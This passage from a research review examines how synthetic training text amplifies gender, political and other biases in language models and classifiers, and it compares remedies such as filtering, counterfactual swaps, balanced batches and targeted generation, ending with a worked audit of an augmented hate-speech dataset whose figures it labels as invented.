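The two models lost almost the same amount of general knowledge, probably because both had trained only on biographies. The model trained on synthetic text was better at recognising professions but much less fair. This strengthens the case against synthetic text, since a general decline can't explain the wider fairness gap, but it also means that neither perplexity nor MMLU was a good sign of collapse.

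It is also unclear whether bias rises before quality falls. The gap rose in the first synthetic round, when MMLU had hardly changed, but its largest jump came in round four, after MMLU had already fallen by more than 6 points. In a different experiment, reported in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored the text itself for gibberish, on a scale where 3 is clean. The score fell from 2.54 to between 2.28 and 2.31 in the first synthetic round, the same round in which political bias rose most. MMLU scores barely changed, so bias can seem to rise first because the quality test is insensitive.

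Quality did decline in the recursive few-shot run, where accuracy on professions dropped from 80 to 72 percent and MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Meanwhile, the gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and fell to 13.45 by round five. This narrowing is a poor sign of fairness, because a model that guessed between two professions would be right half the time for both men and women and have no gap. Similarly, Wang, Cai and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between easy and hard maths problems shrank as their models got worse at maths.

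The other measures of bias in the biography experiment are harder to interpret. The gap between how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies grew steadily with synthetic text, which Proskurina and colleagues count as support, but it grew about as much with human text. In the recursive seeded run, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version ended slightly below its starting level. A third measure, of how differently the model treats stereotypes about different genders, doubled in that run but has no published control.

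### A pull towards the model's own level

Kattamuri and colleagues used the design without training any model. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write five new ones from each. They repeated this with the new instructions up to the third generation, which contained 6,250. They ran the experiment on three starting sets with different amounts of bias. They counted an instruction as biased if, according to another language model, its meaning was much closer to typical male jobs than to typical female ones, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of biased instructions.

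| Starting set | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 8.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Medium bias | 18.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| High bias | 27.3 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 20.3 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, at about 11 to 13 percent, and that its output moves there from either side. A simple rule would produce this behaviour. If a generator rewrites a fraction r of the relevant details according to its own habits and copies the rest, then

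new share = (1 − r) × old share + r × the generator's own share.

Suppose a generator writes "she" for 10 percent of engineers and rewrites half of all pronouns in each round. A dataset that uses "she" for 30 percent of engineers would go to 20, 15 and 12.5 percent over three rounds, while one that starts at 4 percent would go to 7, 8.5 and 9.25. The generator adds bias to the first dataset but reduces it in the second, which was more biased than the generator to begin with. Someone deciding whether to augment would therefore need to compare the dataset's bias with the generator's.

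The evidence that the two sets converge on a single level of bias is suggestive but weak. The high-bias set was still at 20 percent and, at its rate of decline, would need about three more generations to reach 13 percent. The low-bias set started at 8 percent, which is only four of 50 instructions, so two more biased instructions at the start would have eliminated the rise. Measured bias can also fall because the instructions are no longer about jobs.

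A second measure was how often instructions with a gendered pronoun paired it with the stereotypical job. This rose from 20 to 34 percent in the low-bias set and from 47 to 58 percent in the medium one, and stayed at 54 percent in the high one. Kattamuri and colleagues treat this as a different pattern, though the sets could also be moving towards a higher level, perhaps 55 percent. The medium set became more biased on this measure even though it became less biased on the first.

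The model never changed, so its own level of bias stayed fixed. In recursive training, the model learns from its own output, so that level can change from round to round. The small Qwen model's growing gap is therefore compatible with Gemma's steady pull.

### Why the results disagree

Restarting the model makes a clear difference. Wang, Cai and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 continue US news articles, and a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. They reduced the share of left-leaning articles in each round to imitate users who leave a service that serves them badly. That change alone could push the model to the right, so they ran the same rounds with human text. The table gives the percentage of right-leaning continuations.

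| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, synthetic text | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Same model, human text | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Fresh copy, synthetic text | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Fresh copy, human text | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

When a fresh copy of the model was trained each round, the bias had almost stopped growing by round three, and synthetic text differed from human text by only 4 points. When the same model kept training from round to round, the difference was nearly 12 points.

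In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When each round started with a fresh copy, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 runs in which models trained on free-form documents, and the stronger trait generally came with less coherent text. In one case, the model wrote mostly lucky emojis by the end. Traits grew reliably when the researchers instead kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model.

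Roe and colleagues studied personality traits, so their results don't directly contradict the biography experiment. They also counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have treated a slow drift of 5 points as stability.

Model size doesn't explain much of the difference between these results. The bias grew in models with half a billion and 8 billion parameters, while Roe and colleagues mostly saw no growth in models with up to 32 billion. None of these experiments used models close in size to the largest of 2026.

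Adding human text usually helps limit bias, as long as that text is balanced. Wang, Wu and colleagues began with 1,518 news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Without any human text in later rounds, the right-leaning share of GPT-2's articles rose from 54 percent to a peak of 68. When a tenth of the real articles were mixed back in, the share fell to 42 percent by round ten, and when all earlier batches were kept, it fell to 43. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that keeping earlier batches only slowed the rise in bias. Li and colleagues used fresh human text for half of the biographies over five rounds, but the model's recommendations still drifted.

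When Wang, Wu and colleagues started from centrist articles alone, mixing in human-written ones kept the text readable, but the centrist share still rose from 73 to 88 percent. They call this amplification, but it is closer to reproduction, because all of the human articles were centrist and the model moved towards that skew without exceeding it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also examined GPT-2's neurons for signs that bias and collapse have separate causes. Changes in 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons were correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons. They take this small overlap as evidence of different mechanisms. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the result fits the idea that the two problems are largely unrelated, but it doesn't show that they involve different parts of the model.

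Decoding probably matters as well. In that experiment, GPT-2 always chose the most likely next word, which should be unstable according to Taori and Hashimoto's theory. The biography experiment used sampling at a temperature of 0.9 and the gap still grew, so sampling does not guarantee stability.

### One round of augmentation

Ordinary augmentation usually involves a single pass, so its closest match in these experiments is the first synthetic round with a fresh copy of the model. In the biography experiment, that round raised the gap from 13.2 to 16.4 with few-shot generation and to 17.5 with seeded generation. These increases were between half and four-fifths of the largest reached in any of the five rounds, so most of the harm in the seeded case didn't depend on repetition.

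This setup differs from augmentation because the synthetic biographies replaced the human ones. Keeping the originals would probably make the increase smaller. The generator and the classifier were also the same model, a condition that helped hidden biases spread in the experiments described earlier. None of the experiments over several rounds included a small classifier trained on a chatbot's paraphrases.

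Text can go through several rounds of augmentation without anyone planning it. A developer might paraphrase a public dataset that already contains paraphrases, or use a generator trained partly on its predecessor's output. If the synthetic texts in a dataset aren't labeled, the developer can't reliably exclude them.

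## Trials of remedies and checks

Researchers have tried discarding suspicious copies, changing how a classifier trains on them, and making the generator's output more balanced. Most of these improved one measure but left another unchanged or worse.

### Discarding copies with disputed labels

A common safeguard against wrong labels is to train a classifier on the original data and discard every generated copy whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. Casula and colleagues did this with their paraphrases of social-media posts. For Llama-2, the filter cut the number of paraphrases from 28,289 to 20,187, and the share labelled hateful fell from 26 to 2 percent, so it removed about 95 percent of the paraphrases labelled hateful but only about 5 percent of those labelled harmless. The hateful share fell to 4 percent with Mistral and 3 percent with Mixtral.

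The filter was right to discard many of those paraphrases, because paraphrasing had made many hateful posts harmless. But of all the paraphrases of hateful posts, the annotators' figures imply that between a tenth and a half were still hateful, and the filter kept only 5 to 12 percent across the three models. It may therefore have discarded most of the paraphrases that were correctly labeled hateful.

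Filtering the paraphrases nearly restored the score on posts from the original collection but erased the gain on HateCheck. Adding the original posts to the filtered paraphrases recovered some of that gain, with a macro-F1 on HateCheck of about 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the originals alone and 0.56 to 0.62 for the originals with unfiltered paraphrases. Casula and colleagues suggest that the filter had overfitted the original data and misjudged texts that differed too much from it.

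A filter like this can also bring back the original data's bias. Suppose a generator exactly copies the earlier set of 1,000 invented comments. The filter catches 80 percent of hateful comments whether or not they contain the identity term, but it wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless comments with the term and 10 percent of those without it.

| | All copies | Copies that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
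| Hateful, with the term | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless, with the term | 100 | 70 |
| Hateful, without the term | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless, without the term | 700 | 630 |
| Odds ratio | 7 | 9 |

Every label was right before filtering, so the filter alone raised the odds ratio. It removed the 100 harmless comments that the classifier gets wrong, 30 of which contain the term. Those comments could have helped to correct the classifier. A developer who uses a filter should at least count what it discards by label and by group.

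### Swapping the group's name

Counterfactual augmentation copies a training text, replaces one group's name with another's, and adds the copy to the training data with the same label. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested it on a neural network trained on Wikipedia comments. Without a remedy, the network gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent.

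They compared the swapped copies with two other remedies. One replaced every group's name with the same placeholder. The other, called logit pairing, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here g(x) is the network's raw score for a comment, g(x′) is its score after a swap, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The first two columns show how much the toxicity probability of a short, harmless comment changed when the name changed. The last two show the average difference in error rates between pairs of identity terms.

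| | Change, names used in training | Change, other names | False-positive gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The swapped copies narrowed the false-positive gap by nearly a quarter but otherwise did little. "Some people are gay" still scored 82 percent. On harmless sentences built from templates, the effect of changing the name grew from 0.180 to 0.226.

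The placeholder made the network treat the listed names identically, but it then scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 61 percent, so it would flag them at the usual threshold of 50 percent. With the penalty, both scored 14 percent. But the placeholder and the penalty each widened the true-positive gap, and the network caught fewer toxic comments that named a group.

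Part of that loss comes from swaps that make no sense. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a copied label would be wrong. Garg and colleagues also note that "black power" becomes much more likely to be toxic when it is changed to "white power". Other sentences need more than one change, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to temple". The network with the strong penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original network had caught, and one of the researchers judged that a swap could change the right label for 27 of them. The penalized network also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, and none of those had this problem.

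Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected fewer bad swaps. The network still treated the names almost alike in toxic comments, because its internal representations of them had become very similar.

The list of word pairs also matters. Wadhwa and colleagues started with ten pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and found more by searching for words that appear in similar contexts. The improvement described earlier depended on the longer list. Augmentation with only the ten original pairs barely moved the average change in score on toxic-comment data, from 0.0084 to 0.0086. Their examples of further pairs include "guy" and "wife", which would turn "He's a nice guy" into "He's a nice wife". They leave checking the pairs to later work.

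### Warnings, masks and matched averages

Li and colleagues tried three remedies during fine-tuning, one for each of their conjectures about why generated text passes on bias.

- **A warning.** They put a sentence such as "The following text may contain bias" before each generated text, in the hope that the model would treat it with caution.
- **Masking.** They replaced names and words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, and changed "he" and "she" to "they".
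- **Loss alignment.** They added a penalty for differences between the model's internal representations of real and generated text.

The penalty is

L = (E₀[φ(x, y)] − Eₐ[φ(x, y)])²,

where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers with which the model represents a question x and its answer y. E₀ is the average over the original texts and Eₐ the average over the generated ones. Because φ is a list, the square means the squared distance between the two averages.

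The penalty compares only averages, so it can miss serious differences between the real and generated biographies. Suppose one of the numbers records how typical a person's career is, from 0 to 1. Half of the real biographies score 0.2 and half score 0.8, while every generated biography scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the penalty is zero, although the generated text contains no unusual careers. The averages also combine men and women, so opposite errors for the two groups could cancel out.

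The table summarises the results for Llama 3.1, focusing on the prompt types that had done the most harm. "Share" is the proportion of the training data that is synthetic.

| Task | Warning | Masking | Loss alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising women's professions | Best overall | Helped least | Helped most with contrastive and neutral prompts |
| Recommending salaries | Helped with some prompts | Weaker, especially at high shares | Best, in nearly all cases |
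| Choosing whom to hire | Modest gain at a 5% share | Weaker | Best, at shares up to 20% |
| Detecting bias and abuse | A few gains | Small gains, mainly at a 5% share | Some gains with contrastive prompts |
| Writing stories | Gains only with contrastive explicit prompts | A few gains at low shares | Slight gains with intersectional prompts |

The warning depends on the model recognising the bias, which may be why it worked better for gender and professions than for cultural values. Li and colleagues suggest that it amplified the bias when 5 percent of the training set came from prompts that made the model choose between a man and a woman, because it drew attention to the contrast. Masking removes the word "she" but leaves any difference in how the biographies describe women's careers.

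Even the gains were often small. The scale in the chart of averages for detecting bias and abuse spans only about one point out of 100. With GPT-4o-mini, generated text had reduced men's salaries and their share of hiring recommendations. The warning raised salaries with almost every type of prompt, but noticeably changed hiring only with the more explicit ones. Masking raised both men's salaries and their share of hiring recommendations, but the gap between men and women remained.

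Li and colleagues conclude that changing fine-tuning alone can't deal with subtle biases, and that developers also need to design the generation step carefully.

### Balancing the generated text

Kattamuri and colleagues tested ways to reduce bias in an experiment where Gemma wrote new instructions from old ones for three generations. One method, contrastive augmentation, paired gendered instructions with gender-swapped versions, producing phrases such as "male nurse" and "female engineer". Another removed strongly stereotyped instructions. As a control, they added neutral instructions until the dataset was as large as the contrastive one.

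They then trained a simple classifier to guess the gender associated with each instruction. The score is the difference between the predicted probabilities of "male" and "female", so a lower score is supposed to mean a fairer result.

| Starting bias | No remedy | Contrastive | Stereotypes removed | Neutral text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.424 |
| Medium | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
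| High | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.108 |

Kattamuri and colleagues report an average reduction of 91 percent for contrastive augmentation. That figure compares the average scores, which the low-bias set dominates. The three separate reductions average 75 percent, and the reduction was only 32 percent in the high-bias set, where a remedy matters most. Adding neutral text as a control didn't help on average, which supports the idea that the swapped content caused the reduction. Removing stereotyped instructions nearly doubled the score in the medium set, perhaps because it also removed useful variety.

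The score is hard to trust because, without any remedy, it was highest for the set that started with the least bias and lowest for the set that started with the most. Adding the opposite gender to gendered instructions also almost guarantees that the two genders even out. A test on a real task, such as recognising professions, would be more convincing.

Wyllie and colleagues changed which examples each model trained on, without altering the generated data. A neural network usually learns from small batches, and the researchers tried to give each batch equal numbers of every combination of group and label. For a batch of 100 with four combinations, the target would be 25 of each. Their method would typically draw 125 candidates, take up to 25 of each combination, and fill any remaining places at random. If only ten candidates belonged to the smallest combination, the batch would still be uneven.

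Balanced batches reduced unfairness on three of four image datasets in chains of classifiers where each was trained on the previous one's labels. Balancing failed on FairFace, a set of face photographs, because the image generator produced too few adequate pictures of people who weren't white for the sampling to select.

Measures of fairness also conflicted. With coloured handwritten digits, the balanced batches kept narrowing the difference in how often each group received the favourable label, but after about 15 rounds the difference in error rates started to grow. This second measure counts errors against the original labels, so a classifier that moves away from skewed labels can look less fair.

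When Wyllie and colleagues also trained a chain of image generators, balancing the generators' batches preserved groups and labels better than balancing the classifiers' batches. The drawback is that selecting rare examples more often may expose them to more rounds of copying and damage. These results are for images, and the method needs a group label for every example. To use it on text, a developer would have to identify the groups mentioned in each comment, including those mentioned without a familiar identity term.

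### Science answers by English learners

Generated text has reduced unfairness in the automatic scoring of school tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, used short science answers by eighth-grade students in California, which people had scored 0, 1 or 2. About 14 percent came from students still learning English, and few of those had the top score. They trained on about 1,400 answers to each question, which should include 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners. With so few examples, a model can learn to treat fluent English as a sign of good science.

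Their method, BRIDGE, had GPT-4o restate the science from one student's top-scoring answer in the style of a real answer by another student, an English learner. A second classifier then discarded answers that looked machine-written. The researchers added 20 of the remaining answers to the training set. For comparison, they instead added 20 duplicates, 20 paraphrases or 20 more real answers of the same kind.

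English learners received fewer top scores even from the human raters, so the researchers measured how much the model widened that gap. The table gives the increase in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Question | No addition | Duplicates | Paraphrases | Real answers | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
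| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

BRIDGE reduced the amplification on four of the five questions, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Paraphrasing made the amplification slightly worse on average. A paraphrase can only reword one of the few answers already in the group, while BRIDGE adds scientific content from other students' answers.

The effects were small, and the standard deviation between runs was often as large as the improvement. Wang and colleagues report statistically significant reductions for questions 1 and 5. BRIDGE did no better than adding no data on question 4, which had the most amplification to begin with. Even adding real answers didn't help there, so the problem may not have been a simple shortage of examples.

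The authenticity filter mattered most on question 3, where BRIDGE without it left the amplification at 0.71 points. Unlike Casula and colleagues' filter, which compared the label with a biased classifier's prediction, it checked whether an answer looked real. But the generated answers received the top score automatically, and the published quality checks were only spot checks. The method also assumes that style and content can be separated, which is reasonable for a science test but much less so for toxicity, where changing the style can change the label.

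### Making use of a biased translator

A translation system's bias can be useful if researchers know what it is. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a program to rewrite German in gender-fair language, which explicitly includes all genders, such as "Lehrer:innen" instead of "Lehrer", the masculine word for teachers. They needed millions of pairs of biased and gender-fair sentences, which didn't exist.

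Researchers collected gender-fair sentences written by people and translated them into English and back. In a hand-checked sample, about 90 percent of the gender-fair forms came back masculine. The researchers then trained a model to undo this change, using the biased translation as the input and the human sentence as the correct output.

Round-trip translation changed more than the gendered words, so the researchers put only the altered gendered words back into the original sentence. They also retrained the translation system to produce more feminine forms, because the rewriter would otherwise have been trained mostly on masculine ones. They used a language model to write extra examples with singular nouns.

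On news sentences with gendered words, the unaltered text differed from the gender-fair version by 20.56 percent of words. The simplest rewriter reduced this to 17.95 percent, an existing system based on hand-written rules to 15.01 percent, and the full rewriter to 13.18 percent. The researchers also asked 294 volunteers to rate how gender-fair six paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the rewritten versions 2.93 and versions corrected by a person 3.98. The volunteers came from groups that campaign against gender discrimination, so other German speakers might rate the texts differently.

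BRIDGE and the rewriter both started with a known problem and a way to tell whether the generated text addressed it. Wang and colleagues knew that top-scoring answers by English learners were scarce, and they took the content and style from real students. Amrhein and colleagues knew that translation rendered people as male, and they kept the human-written sentence as the training target. Blind augmentation copies everything without specifying what should change and what should stay the same.

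When back-translation changes a classifier's training text, the human label may no longer be right. The rewriter's training data also pairs a machine-made input with something a person supplied, but there it is a human sentence, which is still the right answer however biased the translation is.

### Checking one augmented dataset

Suppose a developer has 20,000 comments labelled hateful or harmless and adds one paraphrase of each. Of the originals, 1,000 contain a term for gay people. All figures in this example are invented.

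The cheapest check is to count identity terms by label before and after.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals with the term | 400 | 600 | 40.0% |
| Paraphrases with the term | 360 | 420 | 46.2% |
| Combined | 760 | 1,020 | 42.7% |

The paraphrasing model kept the term in 90 percent of hateful comments but only 70 percent of harmless ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference with this many comments, but the evidence would be borderline with a tenth as many. The count is therefore of little use for groups that the data rarely mention.

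A count also misses changes of meaning, such as a deleted "not" or a lesbian couple rewritten as a man and his wife. If the generator replaces a slur with a neutral term for the same group, the count of the group's mentions may even rise without showing why, so the developer should count slurs separately.

People need to read a sample of the paraphrases to find changes in meaning. The developer could draw 200 paraphrases from each combination of label and group, and as many originals. The paraphrases should be chosen by what their originals said, because choosing only those that still name the group would miss those that dropped it. Annotators should relabel each text and record which groups it mentions, as Casula and colleagues' annotators did, without knowing its old label or whether a machine wrote it.

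| | Originals that got a new label | Paraphrases that got a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about gay people | 10% | 30% |
| Harmless, about gay people | 6% | 7% |
| Hateful, other | 10% | 18% |
| Harmless, other | 4% | 5% |

The original comments show how often annotators disagree when no model has changed the text. After accounting for this disagreement, paraphrasing changed about 20 percent of the hateful comments about gay people and 8 percent of the other hateful comments. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

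These eight samples, 1,600 texts in total, could still miss rare errors. If one paraphrase in 200 contained a particular mistake, a sample of 200 would have a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of it. Annotators also bring their own biases, and they can't see a preference that shows up only in how often ordinary words appear.

The developer can look for the effects of such hidden problems by training three sets of classifiers: one on the originals, one on the originals repeated twice, and one on the originals and paraphrases. Each set should include perhaps ten runs with different random starting points. The test comments should be real, unaltered, and labeled by people, and the thresholds should make every classifier flag the same share of comments overall.

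| Training data | Harmless comments about gay people flagged | Other harmless comments flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| Originals twice | 20% | 9% | 11 points |
| Originals and paraphrases | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

Paraphrasing seems to add 5 points to the gap compared with the originals alone, but repetition accounts for one of those points. Repetition can account for a larger share in real data. On question 4 of the science test, paraphrases raised the amplification by 0.67 points and duplicates raised it by 0.44, so repetition alone produced about two thirds of the apparent harm.

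If the gap typically varies by 2 points between runs, the remaining 4-point difference is unlikely to be due to the random starting points. But more runs can't make up for a small test set. With 500 harmless comments about gay people, the rise from 20 to 25 percent is 25 comments, and several of them might share one unusual phrase. The developer should also compare how many hateful comments each classifier misses, since a classifier that flags fewer comments overall could narrow the gap while missing more hateful ones.

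Error rates give no information about groups missing from the test set, and an average for gay people can hide a larger problem for gay Muslims. The comparison with duplicates also doesn't show why the paraphrases did harm. The model might treat gay people differently, or it might damage all informal text, which matters more for groups with few examples. A further comparison with randomly edited copies would help separate these explanations.
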